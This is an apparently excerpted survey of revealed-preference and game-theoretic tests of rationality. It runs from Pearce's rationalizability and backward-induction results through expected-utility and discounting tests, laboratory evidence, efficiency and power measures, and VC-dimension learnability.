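When players move in turn, they can learn from each other's moves. Suppose Ann can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her, or go out. If she goes out, Bob hears about it, and each then chooses a concert or a film without knowing the other's choice. Meeting at the concert is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and meeting at the film is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob. If they miss each other, both get nothing.

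In one equilibrium, Ann stays at home because Bob would go to the film. Bob's plan does not lower his payoff, since he expects Ann to stay in, and both strategies survive the ordinary procedure. Pearce proposed a sequential version that rules out this equilibrium. When Bob hears that Ann has gone out, he must look for an explanation in which she is rational. Going out to see the film could bring her at most 1, less than she would get at home, so she must be going to the concert. Bob therefore goes to the concert, and Ann, expecting this, goes out.

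Like the analyst, Bob looks for beliefs that would make sense of an observed action. But he also assumes that Ann has thought about how he would respond. His reasoning follows what game theorists call the best-rationalization principle, under which players keep believing that the others are rational and reason well about each other for as long as the moves so far allow it.

Players can also solve many sequential games by backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last move, then at the one before, and so on back to the start. *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* proves that the two methods predict the same outcome when players see every earlier move and no relevant payoffs tie. Their predictions may still differ for what players would do at points the game never reaches.

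Pearce also suggested a stronger version for players who are cautious as well as rational. Suppose a driver can lock her car without any effort, and a thief nearby would be worse off if he tried the door. The ordinary procedure rules out the thief trying the door but allows the driver to leave the car unlocked, because she may be certain that he won't try. A cautious driver thinks there is a tiny chance that he will, so she locks the car.

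Heifetz and colleagues developed this idea for sequential games in 2021 under the name prudent rationalizability. They defined it by removing strategies, and *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) shows that removing beliefs gives the same result. De Vito's players use infinitely small probabilities, so they can treat some strategies as infinitely more likely than others without ruling any out. He also proves that the surviving strategies are those left by repeatedly removing weakly dominated ones. Caution can conflict with the best-rationalization principle, because a move that makes sense for a rational player may be one that no cautious player would make. In that case, prudent rationalizability gives priority to caution.

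### If the analyst can invent the game

A group of rational people can produce choices that would look irrational in one person. Suppose Ann either cooks beans or leaves the cooking to Bob, who makes rice or oats. Ann likes rice best and oats least, while Bob prefers oats to rice.

- If there are only rice and beans in the house, Bob would have to make rice, so Ann leaves the cooking to him and they eat rice.
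- If there are only beans and oats, Bob would have to make oats, so Ann cooks beans.
- If there are only oats and rice, Bob has to cook, and he makes oats.

The household chooses rice over beans, beans over oats and oats over rice, the same cycle that the shopper revealed with her three purchases. No single ranking of the foods can explain these choices, even though Ann and Bob each rank the foods consistently and use backward induction.

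A choice function names one option from every possible set of options. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that any choice function, however erratic, can be explained by a finite game in which players see every earlier move. For each set of options, deleting the unavailable options from the game and applying backward induction gives exactly the option chosen. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extends this result to choices that allow ties, and Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend it to random choices.

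If the analyst can invent the players, their preferences and the order of moves, no choices of this kind can refute backward induction. To refute it, the analyst must know something about the game the group was playing.

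## 1986 to 2023: adding beliefs and time to purchase data

The Wald-Pearce lemma is useful only if the analyst knows the agent's utilities. Afriat's test doesn't require them, but it treats a bet on rain as an ordinary good, like rice, so it can't distinguish an expected-utility maximiser from anyone else with stable tastes. Research on purchases of money that is paid out only in some states of the world falls between these two approaches.

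Suppose there are two states, and the agent buys claims that each pay 1 if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call the price of such a claim a state price. The bundle (3, 1) pays 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If the agent assigns probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ to the states, the expected utility of (x₁, x₂) is μ₁u(x₁) + μ₂u(x₂), where u is her utility of money. The analyst sees the prices and bundles and looks for a u, and sometimes probabilities too, that fit every purchase.

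### When the analyst knows the probabilities

A single purchase never fails Afriat's test, but it can refute expected utility if the analyst knows how likely the states are. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, give the example of someone who buys (1, 2) at state prices (1, 2) when the states are equally likely. She spends 5, but the bundle (2, 1) offers the same amounts with the same chances and costs 4, so she could have bought it and spent the remaining 1 on more.

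Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava worked out general conditions in 1986, for agents who are risk averse, so that u is concave. As Echenique sets out, their result and a similar one by Varian come down to a list of inequalities. Every amount the agent received needs a utility number, and every purchase t needs a positive number λ_t, such that

U(a) ≤ U(b) + λ_t (p_s / μ_s)(a − b)

for any two amounts a and b, where b is what purchase t gave her in state s at the price p_s. These differ from Afriat's inequalities in two ways. Each amount of money has a utility number of its own, where Afriat gave one to each bundle. And dividing the price of a state by its probability gives the cost of raising her expected payoff by 1 through that state. A risk-averse agent buys more where this cost is lower. In the example it is 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and she bought more in state 2.

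### When the analyst must guess the beliefs

If the buyer isn't told the probabilities, the same purchase is consistent with expected utility, because the buyer may think state 2 is more likely. Two purchases can still refute expected utility if explaining both would require different beliefs.

Suppose the agent buys (3, 1) at state prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at state prices (1, 1). Her choices satisfy GARP. When she spends 7 on (3, 1), she can't afford (2, 4), which costs 8, so this choice doesn't reveal a preference between them. When she spends 6 on (2, 4), she could have bought (3, 1) for 4, so she reveals that she prefers (2, 4).

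If her choice maximized expected utility, the last coin she spent on each state added the same amount. In symbols, μ_s u′(x_s) = λp_s for each state s, where u′ is the extra utility from a little more money and λ is the expected utility she would gain from one more unit of budget. If she is risk-averse, u′ never rises as the amount of money grows.

- For (3, 1) the condition gives μ₁/μ₂ = 2u′(1)/u′(3), which is at least 2. She must think state 1 at least twice as likely as state 2.
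- For (2, 4) it gives μ₁/μ₂ = u′(4)/u′(2), which is at most 1. She must think state 2 at least as likely as state 1.

No belief meets both requirements. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a way to look for such contradictions in any list of purchases without guessing at beliefs. The trick is to multiply price ratios together so that the beliefs cancel. Here the price ratios are

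2/1 = μ₁u′(3) / μ₂u′(1) and 1/1 = μ₂u′(4) / μ₁u′(2).

In the product, μ₁ and μ₂ cancel, leaving 2 = [u′(3)/u′(1)] × [u′(4)/u′(2)]. Neither fraction can be more than 1, so their product can't be 2.

The general condition is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, where "subjective" means that the probabilities are the agent's own. The analyst lists pairs of amounts from the record, with the larger amount on the left. Each state must appear on the left as often as on the right, so that the beliefs cancel. The same must be true of each purchase, so that the λs cancel. The analyst then divides the price of the larger amount by the price of the smaller one in each pair and multiplies the ratios together. If any such list gives a product greater than 1, no risk-averse expected-utility maximiser made the purchases. Echenique and Saito prove the converse: if no list gives a product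 greater than 1, some concave u and some belief fit the data.

The converse is harder to prove than Afriat's theorem, because the equations contain products of unknown beliefs and unknown marginal utilities. Echenique and Saito take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. The result is a system of linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly check whether it has a solution.

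Beliefs can also cancel when we compare purchases only within the same state. In state 1 the agent bought 3 on one occasion and 2 on the other, and in state 2 she bought 4 and 1. The price ratios for these pairs are again 2/1 and 1/1, so their product is too large here as well. This rules out expected utility, and also any risk-averse agent who adds up a separate utility for each state. For example, the agent could not have made these two purchases even if state 1 were a flood and money were worth more to her during it.

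If she had bought (4, 5) at equal prices instead of (2, 4), a flood in state 1 could explain her choices, because the first 3 she receives there might pay for urgent repairs and more money would then matter much less. Expected utility with the same u in both states would still fail, because buying (4, 5) also requires state 2 to be at least as likely as state 1. An experimenter can therefore choose prices to find out which assumption a subject breaks.

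### Dropping risk aversion

The original pair of purchases is also inconsistent for an agent who likes risk. At prices (2, 1) she bought (3, 1) for 7 when (1, 3) cost only 5, which makes sense only if she thinks state 1 strictly more likely than state 2. But then, at equal prices, she would have bought (4, 2) instead of (2, 4), since they cost the same. This test, which Larry Epstein published in 2000, applies to anyone who has fixed beliefs, cares only about the chances of ending up with each amount, and prefers better chances of more money.

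Risk aversion does make a difference in other cases. Suppose a fair coin decides the state, and a subject buys (4, 0) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 3) at prices (2, 3). If she is risk averse, she would put everything on one side of a fair bet only if u were a straight line between 0 and 4. But then she would not have bought (3, 3), since (3.9, 2.4) also costs 15 and pays more on average.

Checking whether any increasing u fits is harder because, without risk aversion, the condition on the last coin no longer guarantees that a bundle is the best in its budget, and each budget contains infinitely many others. Polisson, Quah and Renou's lattice method reduces the comparison to a finite grid.

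1. Collect every amount the subject ever chose in any state, and add zero. The amounts are 0, 3 and 4.
2. Form all the bundles that use only these amounts. There are nine.
3. Require each purchase to be at least as good as every affordable bundle on this grid, and strictly better than those that cost less than she spent.

At prices (1, 1), the only serious alternative to (4, 0) is (0, 4), which is equally good. At prices (2, 3), she could have bought either (4, 0) or (0, 4) for less than 15, so 2u(3) must be more than u(4) + u(0). The values u(0) = 0, u(3) = 2 and u(4) = 3 work.

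These three values are enough to explain her choices from the full budgets. We can give each amount the utility of the nearest grid amount at or below it, so 3.9 has the same utility as 3. Every bundle she could afford then has the same utility as a grid bundle she could also afford, and we have already checked the grid bundles. The proof also smooths the steps slightly so that more money is always better. These utilities could describe someone who needs 3 for rent and another 1 for her phone bill, and gets almost no use from smaller sums.

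When the probabilities are known, the grid gives a list of linear inequalities. When beliefs are unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, and no general method is equally fast. If there are only two states, the analyst can run an easy test for each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, or 99 tests in all.

### What people do in experiments

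Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested expected utility with unknown probabilities on 127 undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. Each student split 100 tokens between two events at 20 sets of prices. In one task, the events depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag holding unknown proportions of red, yellow and blue. In another, they depended on whether a simulated share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. Half of the questions set one of the three outcomes against the other two, and half set a different outcome against the rest, so a single belief about all three outcomes had to fit all of a student's choices in a task.

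With the share price, 58 per cent of the students satisfied GARP exactly, and with the bag 67 per cent did. None fitted risk-averse subjective expected utility with the share price, and fewer than one in ten did with the bag. About nine in ten tended to buy less of a claim when its relative price was higher, so most were not choosing carelessly, but they didn't adjust in the consistent way that expected utility requires.

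The experimenters then gave the share-price task to members of an American survey panel and analysed the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer. Of these, 44 per cent satisfied GARP exactly and 1.8 per cent fitted subjective expected utility. So the claim that most people maximise some utility function holds exactly only for the students. But most of the panel members who failed GARP came close to satisfying it. A common measure of how close is Afriat's efficiency index, the fraction to which the analyst must shrink every budget before the contradictions disappear. The panel's average was 0.97.

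Ambiguity aversion is the usual explanation for why people violate expected utility when probabilities are unknown. Echenique and colleagues therefore also tested maxmin expected utility, in which the agent has a set of beliefs and judges each bundle by the worst of them. It explained the choices of only one more person across all the samples.

The purchases (3, 1) and (2, 4) show why maxmin may not help. Someone holding (3, 1) is worse off in state 2, so she uses the belief in her set that makes state 1 least likely. Even that belief must make state 1 at least twice as likely as state 2. When she holds (2, 4), she uses the belief that makes state 1 most likely, and that belief must make state 1 no more likely than state 2. Allowing a set of beliefs makes the contradiction worse, because maxmin agents hedge and these purchases each lean heavily toward a different state.

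### Why the lattice results look better

Expected utility did much better when Polisson, Quah and Renou applied their method to older data. In an experiment that Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published in 2007, 93 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 choices between claims on two states with announced probabilities. An efficiency threshold of 0.9 ignores any better bundle that costs more than 90 per cent of what the subject spent. At that threshold, 75 of the 93 satisfied GARP and 48 fitted expected utility. Polisson and colleagues also generated random data that satisfied GARP, and these almost never passed the expected-utility test, so the 48 subjects are unlikely to have passed by chance.

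Most of the gap between these results and Irvine's comes from the allowance for mistakes. Without it, only 2 of the 93 students fitted expected utility, about the same share as in the American panel. The lattice test also lets people who like risk pass, and when Polisson and colleagues required risk aversion too, the 48 fell to 34. The announced probabilities should make the test harder to pass, because they leave the analyst less to adjust, although they may also make the subjects' task easier.

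A mistake can also look small when measured by the money wasted but large when measured by the price the buyer seems to have had in mind. Suppose a subject has a logarithmic utility of money and knows that the states are equally likely. At prices (1, 1), with 6 to spend, her best bundle is (3, 3), but she buys (2, 4). She could have reached the same expected utility with about 5.66, or 94 per cent of her budget, so she passes the 0.9 threshold. Yet (2, 4) would be her best bundle only if state 1 cost twice as much as state 2.

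Echenique and his co-authors measure mistakes as misread prices. The median panel member would fit expected utility only if she had misread relative prices by amounts that differed between budgets by a factor of up to 2.5. An earlier paper, *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018), defends this measure on the grounds that expected utility restricts how people respond to relative prices, which shrinking a budget does not change. The purchases of (3, 1) and (2, 4), for instance, satisfy GARP and so have a perfect efficiency index of 1, though no expected-utility maximiser could have made both. I would not judge expected utility by either set of results alone, because it is a fair rough description of about half of the Berkeley students but describes almost nobody exactly.

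In rank-dependent utility, a richer model, the weight that an agent gives to a state can depend on whether she receives more or less money there than in the other state. At the 0.9 threshold, this model fitted another 15 of the 46 Berkeley students who faced unequal probabilities.

Weaker assumptions lead to fewer predictions. In a later experiment, 207 students in Vancouver first chose bundles and then made 1,863 choices between pairs of lotteries. From the bundles, the rank-dependent model with any increasing u predicted only 78 of the lottery choices, and 48 of those predictions were correct. With risk aversion added, it predicted 949, of which 507 were correct. A version with a specific formula for u predicted all 1,863, and 56 per cent were correct. These choices were unusually hard to predict because the experimenters had picked pairs on which two ways of fitting that formula disagreed.

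### What happens if beliefs can change

All these tests assume that the agent has the same beliefs, or the same set of beliefs, at every purchase. That is reasonable in a laboratory session where nobody learns anything between questions.

The contradiction between (3, 1) and (2, 4) can disappear if the investor reads the news between purchases, as it could for the shopper who read an article about rice and beans. If she has logarithmic utility, she spends on each state a share of her budget equal to the probability she gives it. She spent 6 of her 7 on state 1 when she bought (3, 1), which fits a belief of 6/7 in that state, and 2 of her 6 when she bought (2, 4), which fits a belief of 1/3. A Bayesian would change her belief this way after a signal twelve times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. The same calculation works for any purchase that pays something in every state, so if beliefs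 can differ each time, no list of such purchases can refute expected utility.

### Spending over time

Dates can replace states. In the standard model, exponential discounting, an agent assigns the value u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) to the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ at three dates. The discount factor δ, which is at most 1, measures her patience and takes the place of beliefs.

In 1989 Martin Browning applied Afriat's approach to the life-cycle model, in which people save and borrow to spread their spending over their lives. The analyst sees what one consumer buys at each date, along with prices and interest rates. The consumer has a single lifetime budget, so λ, the value to her of an extra unit of money, is the same whenever she spends it, whereas Afriat allowed a different λ for each purchase.

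Suppose she buys 2 kilos of rice at a price of 1 and, a year later, 3 kilos at a price of 2, with both prices in today's money. Her choices satisfy GARP, as purchases of a single good always do. But she pays twice as much per kilo in the year when she has more rice and another kilo is worth less to her, and impatience only makes this harder to explain. If she instead bought 3 kilos at 2 and then 2 kilos at 1, a discount factor of one half or less would explain her choices.

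The test also assumes that she foresaw her income. After an unexpected pay rise, an extra unit of money would be worth less to her, and she might sensibly buy more rice at the higher price. If λ can change at every date, the test is no stronger than Afriat's.

Echenique, Imai and Saito published a test of exponential discounting in 2020, for experiments in which each subject plans her spending in advance at several sets of prices. A single plan can fail the test. Suppose that at prices of 2, 1 and 0.8 for money at three dates, a subject plans to receive 3, 2 and 4. She takes more at date 1 than at date 2 although money at date 1 costs twice as much, so her discount factor δ can be at most 0.5. She also takes more at date 3 than at date 2 although money at date 3 is only a fifth cheaper, so δ must be at least 0.8.

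Their axiom has the same form as the one for subjective expected utility. The analyst pairs larger amounts with smaller ones and multiplies the price ratios. The dates of the larger amounts must add up to at least as much as the dates of the smaller ones, a condition that replaces the balancing of states. Here the larger amounts fall at dates 1 and 3 and the smaller ones both fall at date 2, so each side adds up to 4. The product of the price ratios is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which exceeds the axiom's limit of 1.

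### Agents who don't keep to their plans

The plan of 3, 2 and 4 fits an agent with a bias towards the present. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of everything after today by a further factor β, so the agent maximises u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)]. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, money at date 2 counts 0.45 times as much as money at date 1, but money at date 3 counts 0.9 times as much as money at date 2. A concave u can then explain the plan.

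When date 2 arrives, money at date 3 counts for only 0.45 times as much as money at date 2, so she will want to spend more than she planned. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. An experimenter can ask subjects for their plans, but someone working with household spending data usually sees only what people did. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that the gap between plan and action, the defining feature of the theory, then cannot be observed.

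Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford studied this problem in 2021, using one stream of spending for each consumer. They assume the consumer is sophisticated, meaning she knows she will be tempted later and allows for it now. They test whether some u, β and δ satisfy the equations that describe her best choice at each date. The equations include the share of any extra wealth she would spend at each later date, because her present self cares how her future self will use what she saves.

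Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this test is too lenient. It lets the analyst choose those spending shares freely, although in the model they depend on the shape of u. For some falling paths of prices, any spending satisfies the equations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that some data pass although no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer would have produced them. With exponential discounting, any data that satisfy the equations are consistent with the model. Blow and colleagues had reported that the quasi-hyperbolic model explains more households' spending than exponential discounting does, but part of that advantage may come from the test's leniency.

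Echenique and Tserenjigmid have an exact test for data in which the same person chooses from several sets of options, but not for a single stream of spending. The test can distinguish sophisticated agents from naive ones, who expect to keep to their plans. To see how, ignore ties and suppose someone can eat a salad at home or go to a restaurant, where she orders after she arrives.

- One evening the restaurant serves salad and steak, and she goes there and eats steak. Another evening it serves only steak, and she stays at home. A sophisticated agent would have known on the first evening that she would end up with steak, so she can't prefer going out for it one evening and staying at home the next. A naive agent could have gone out meaning to order the salad.
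- One evening the restaurant serves both, and she stays at home. Another evening it serves only salad, and she goes out. A naive agent who prefers the restaurant's salad to her own would have gone out both times. A sophisticated agent might have stayed at home because she knew she would order the steak.

An agent with a stable ranking of the meals could not have made either pair of choices unless she had read a review of the restaurant between the two evenings.

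## 1972 to 2026: how much a finite record rules out

A shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP may be rational, or she may have shopped carelessly at prices that gave her little chance to contradict herself. Conversely, many people who fail the test fail by very little. Economists have measures for both problems, and more recently they have used ideas from machine learning to work out how many observations a test needs.

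### The cost of a contradiction

Afriat proposed his efficiency index in 1972 to measure the size of a failure in money. The shopper who bought (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) spent 5 each day, when the other day's bundle would have cost 4. If the analyst infers a preference only over bundles that cost less than 90 per cent of what she spent, the other bundle still falls below the cut-off of 4.5 on both days, so the contradiction remains. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, or 3.75, the contradiction disappears. Her index is 4/5 because the change happens there.

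If her tastes are stable, then whichever bundle she prefers, she spent 5 on one of the two days even though 4 would have bought something she liked at least as much. She wasted at least a fifth of her money that day.

The index is lenient. An analyst can break a cycle at any step, so the index depends on the step that is easiest to excuse. If she had bought 2.5 kilos of beans and no rice on Monday, that bundle would have cost only 2.5 on Tuesday, half of what she spent that day. Her index would still be 4/5, because excusing Monday's purchase would be enough to break the cycle.

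The index also doesn't count contradictions. Someone with one contradictory pair among 50 choices can have the same index as someone who contradicts herself constantly. Economists who want a count use the Houtman-Maks index, which is based on the smallest number of purchases the analyst must delete for the rest to satisfy GARP.

The index also cannot distinguish waste from learning. The shopper who read an article between the two days has the same index, although she wasted nothing.

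### How often a careless shopper passes

A shopper may also satisfy GARP by luck. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) traces the usual check for this to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to calculate the power of revealed preference tests, meaning the probability that a shopper who chooses at random fails.

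In the rice and beans example, she has 5 to spend each day. On Monday she can buy anything from 5 kilos of rice to 2.5 kilos of beans, and the two days' budget lines cross at 5/3 kilos of each. Her Monday purchase can conflict with Tuesday's only if it would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday, which requires less than 5/3 kilos of rice. If she picks a point at random along Monday's line, her rice is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 5, so this happens one time in three. By the same reasoning, a random Tuesday purchase would have cost less than 5 on Monday one time in three. A contradiction requires both, so random behaviour produces one only one time in nine and passes the test eight times in nine.

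A third budget makes the test much stronger. Suppose that on Wednesday both goods cost 1 and she has 10/3 to spend, so that this line passes through the same crossing point. A random purchase then contains more rice than beans with probability 2/3 on Monday, 1/2 on Wednesday and 1/3 on Tuesday. She contradicts herself if she buys more beans than rice on one day and more rice than beans on a day when rice is relatively dearer. Going from the day when rice is cheapest to the day when it is dearest, she passes only with these patterns:

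- rice every time, with probability 1/9;
- rice, rice, beans, with probability 2/9;
- rice, beans, beans, with probability 2/9;
- beans every time, with probability 1/9.

These add up to 2/3, so the third budget has raised the power from 1/9 to 1/3.

Power also depends on the prices, and it can mislead when the analyst excuses small mistakes. Suppose two budgets have prices (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), with 2.1 to spend on each. A random shopper contradicts herself about 23 per cent of the time, twice as often as with the original pair. But because the prices are so similar, her index can never fall below 10/11, or about 0.91, so an analyst who excuses any shopper above 0.9 would excuse them all. On the original budgets, the same allowance cuts the power from 11 per cent to 7.

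Random choice along the budget line may also be a poor model of how irrational people shop. In 2013 James Andreoni and colleagues proposed drawing the random purchases from choices that people actually made. If most people spend about half their money on each good, then on the original budgets they would buy 2.5 kilos of the cheaper good and 1.25 of the more expensive one. Purchases drawn from their choices would rarely conflict, so the test would be much weaker than Bronars's figure suggests.

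Andreoni and colleagues also measured how close people who pass the test come to failing it. The shopper who bought (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1) spent 4 each day, when the other bundle would have cost 5. The analyst would have to enlarge both budgets by 25 per cent before her choices conflicted. Passing would have been more impressive if a tiny enlargement had been enough.

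### Subtracting the easy passes

Surveys and experiments usually report the share of people who pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that a high share may be a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would have passed. They correct for this with predictive success, a measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. It is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible data that would pass.

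On the two rice and beans budgets, random shoppers would pass 8/9 of the time. If 95 real shoppers in 100 passed, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If only 80 in 100 passed with the third budget included, it would be 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. The lower pass rate is better evidence for rationality, because random shoppers would pass only 67 times in 100 on the three budgets. A theory that allows every choice always scores zero, and a negative score means that people fail more often than random shoppers would.

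Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform. In one sample of 671 Spanish households, each observed for at most eight quarters, the share satisfying GARP was statistically indistinguishable from the share expected under random choice. The households that passed may well be rational, but passing is little evidence that they are.

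### Questionnaires that cannot refute a theory

Bronars's method gives the power of one particular set of budgets. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, ask how large an experiment must be before its size alone guarantees that it could have refuted a theory. They imagine a researcher who wants her theory to pass and can choose the questions but not the subject's answers. A sceptical journal editor suspects that she has picked questions for which any answers would fit the theory.

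A theory's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the length of the longest questionnaire for which the theory can explain every possible pattern of answers. For any longer questionnaire, at least one pattern would refute the theory.

Suppose there are two states and an agent can accept or refuse bets with payoffs in units of utility. One bet pays −1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Expected utility can explain either answer to this question. Now add the opposite bet, which pays 2 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. Refusing the first bet makes sense only if state 1 has a probability of at least 2/3, and refusing the second only if it has a probability of at most 1/3. An agent who refuses both therefore cannot be maximising expected utility. She could be a maxmin agent, who judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across a set of beliefs. Maxmin can explain all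 four patterns of answers, so these two questions cannot refute it. With only two states, any three questions could refute it.

With more states, the theories differ greatly in how many questions it takes to make refutation possible. Basu and Echenique show that the VC dimension of expected utility grows in proportion to the number of states, and with 10 states 11 questions are enough. The dimension of Choquet expected utility, in which the weights an agent gives to events need not add up like probabilities, grows exponentially. With 10 states, a researcher could write 252 questions that would not refute it whatever the answers, and with 20 states more than 180,000. For maxmin with three or more states, the number of such questions has no limit.

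The reason is that the bets a maxmin agent accepts form a convex set: if she accepts two bets, she also accepts any average of them. The set must include every bet that cannot lose, but it can otherwise have almost any convex shape. A researcher can choose bets arranged like points on a circle. Whichever points the subject accepts, a polygon with those points as its corners leaves all the others outside, so some set of beliefs explains the answers. This fails with two states, because the set is then a wedge, and its two edges cannot bend around many points.

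A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be refuted. Barring ties, three answers refute maxmin if an agent accepts two bets and refuses their average. The much weaker theory that she has a consistent ranking also has infinite VC dimension and can also be refuted. A thousand choices between pairs cannot refute it if no option ever appears twice, but three pairwise choices among the same three options can, if they form a cycle. With theories like these, the editor has to check which questions were asked as well as how many.

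The dimension also determines how well an analyst can predict. In machine learning, a theory is learnable if some number of randomly drawn questions is enough to predict nearly all of an agent's other choices with high probability. The number must be the same for every agent the theory allows and every way of drawing the questions. By a standard theorem, a theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the dimension. Expected utility is therefore easy to learn. Maxmin with three or more states is not learnable, because an analyst can find beliefs that fit all the answers so far and still predict the next ones badly.

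These results assume that the analyst knows the agent's utilities. If the analyst also had to estimate how the agent values money, the dimensions would be larger. Limiting the maxmin agent's set of beliefs to a polygon or similar shape with a fixed maximum number of corners would make the dimension finite.

### When estimates reach the true preference

A preference that fits an agent's observed choices may still be far from her true preference. Chambers and colleagues study an agent who answers more and more questions, each a choice between two options. They prove that any preferences that fit her answers converge to her true preference as the answers accumulate, provided three conditions hold.

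1. The questions cover enough ground. The options in them come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the analyst eventually compares every pair of options used.
2. The analyst considers only preferences that are locally strict. If such a preference ranks x at least as high as y, then arbitrarily close to x and y there are two options of which the first is strictly better. This excludes an agent who is indifferent among everything.
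3. The set of preferences under consideration is closed, which means that if preferences in the set approach some limit, the limit is in the set too.

The first two conditions ensure that any two different preferences eventually lead to different choices on some question. The result also fails without the third. Suppose someone always prefers a larger share of a cake, and the analyst asks about every share except none at all. When the questions cover only tenths of the cake, the answers fit a preference that ranks a tenth lowest, rises steadily from there, and treats no cake as being as good as the whole cake. When they cover hundredths, the answers fit a similar preference with its lowest point at a hundredth, and so on. Each of these preferences is locally strict and fits every answer given so far, so the analyst never learns that the agent ranks getting nothing last.

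Chambers and colleagues show that this can always happen if the analyst allows every locally strict preference. Whatever the true preference, some preferences fit all the answers and still approach total indifference. Assuming that more is better solves the problem. It rules out the strange preferences in the cake example, and together with a weak form of transitivity it makes the set closed.

The result extends to agents who make mistakes, provided that on every question the agent is more likely to choose the option she prefers than the other one. The analyst picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate also approaches the true preference, even if the analyst does not know how often the agent errs or on which questions. Their proof does not need a finite VC dimension, but when the dimension is finite, they can also calculate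 how quickly the estimate improves, whatever the agent's preference.

### Errors in the record and in the shopper

GARP makes no allowance for errors in the data. Suppose a shopper always wants equal amounts of rice and beans, so on the original budgets she buys 5/3 kilos of each on both days. If a survey taker mistakenly records (1.6, 1.7) for Monday and (1.7, 1.6) for Tuesday, each recorded bundle costs 5 on its own day and 4.9 on the other. The record violates GARP even though she is rational. Her efficiency index is 0.98, so an analyst who allows for even small errors would count her as rational, but would also count as rational some people who did make small mistakes in choosing.

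In 2021 Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev developed a statistical test that explicitly models measurement error as the source of randomness. An earlier test by Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye (2018) allows for variation in tastes instead, by comparing the purchases of a whole population with what rational people with different tastes could have bought.

Gauthier and colleagues take another approach, in which the shopper and the record are both exact and only the budgets are random. They want to measure power without having to say how an irrational shopper would behave. Instead they assume that her purchases change smoothly, so that a small change in prices or income can change what she buys only by a limited amount, and that the analyst knows the limit. Without some such assumption, she could behave perfectly on every budget in the record and absurdly on all the others. The argument then has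 three steps:

1. After enough randomly drawn budgets, every smooth rule that fits her purchases is probably close to her actual rule, on average across budgets.
2. If her actual rule is far from every rational one, then no rational rule fits the data.
3. An exact test such as GARP rejects whenever no rational rule fits, so it probably rejects her. It never rejects a rational shopper.

Gauthier and colleagues' theorems give a number of purchases sufficient to detect any chosen distance from rationality with any chosen probability. That number can be very large. With four goods, their general bound requires more than a hundred times as many purchases to detect a deviation half as large, though the requirement grew much more slowly in their simulations. The bound also depends on how fast the consumer's purchases can change, which an analyst rarely knows. Gauthier and colleagues describe the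 theorems as mainly proofs of what is possible.

They simulated shoppers who deviated from rational demand by known amounts and looked for the smallest number of purchases at which a test detected at least 90 per cent of them. For small deviations, the test of ordinary utility maximisation needed many purchases, while the tests of expected utility and of homothetic preferences (under which a richer shopper buys the same goods in the same proportions) needed only a modest number. All of the tests detected large deviations easily. The tests would be less effective on real survey data, because the simulated prices varied more than prices usually do.

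### When more purchases would not help

Some records are too short to rule out much, a problem that more data of the same kind will solve. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, show that a single purchase leaves wide bounds on which other bundles the shopper finds equally good, and that the bounds narrow as purchases accumulate.

Other records are long but contain the wrong observations. A thousand purchases at the same relative prices, for instance, cannot violate GARP. Yet some hypotheses can't be tested without such purchases. Quasi-homotheticity, for example, means that spending on each good rises in a straight line with income. According to Crawford and De Rock, if relative prices are different on every occasion, any purchases that satisfy GARP are also consistent with quasi-homotheticity. Testing it therefore requires some purchases at the same relative prices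 but different incomes.

Some hypotheses cannot be refuted by any record of a given kind. No list of purchases at ordinary prices can show that a shopper's utility is not concave, although her choices between hampers of goods could. If an agent only has to pick one option, no record can refute the hypothesis that she is indifferent between all of them. No list of purchases can refute expected utility if hidden news may change her beliefs each time.

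## 1996 to 2026: when unseen information can explain everything

Hidden news is no longer a problem if the analyst can see everything the agent learns. Green and Park (1993), in *Bayes Contingent Plans*, imagine someone who can go to a concert, go to the opera or stay at home. She knows what the orchestra is playing, but not which of two operas is being performed. If she had to decide now, she would go to the opera. But once the newspaper announces which opera it is, she will prefer to stay at home, whichever it is.

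No tastes or beliefs can explain this. Each option's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after the two possible announcements, weighted by how likely she thinks each announcement is. If staying at home is better than the opera after both announcements, it must also be better before she opens the newspaper.

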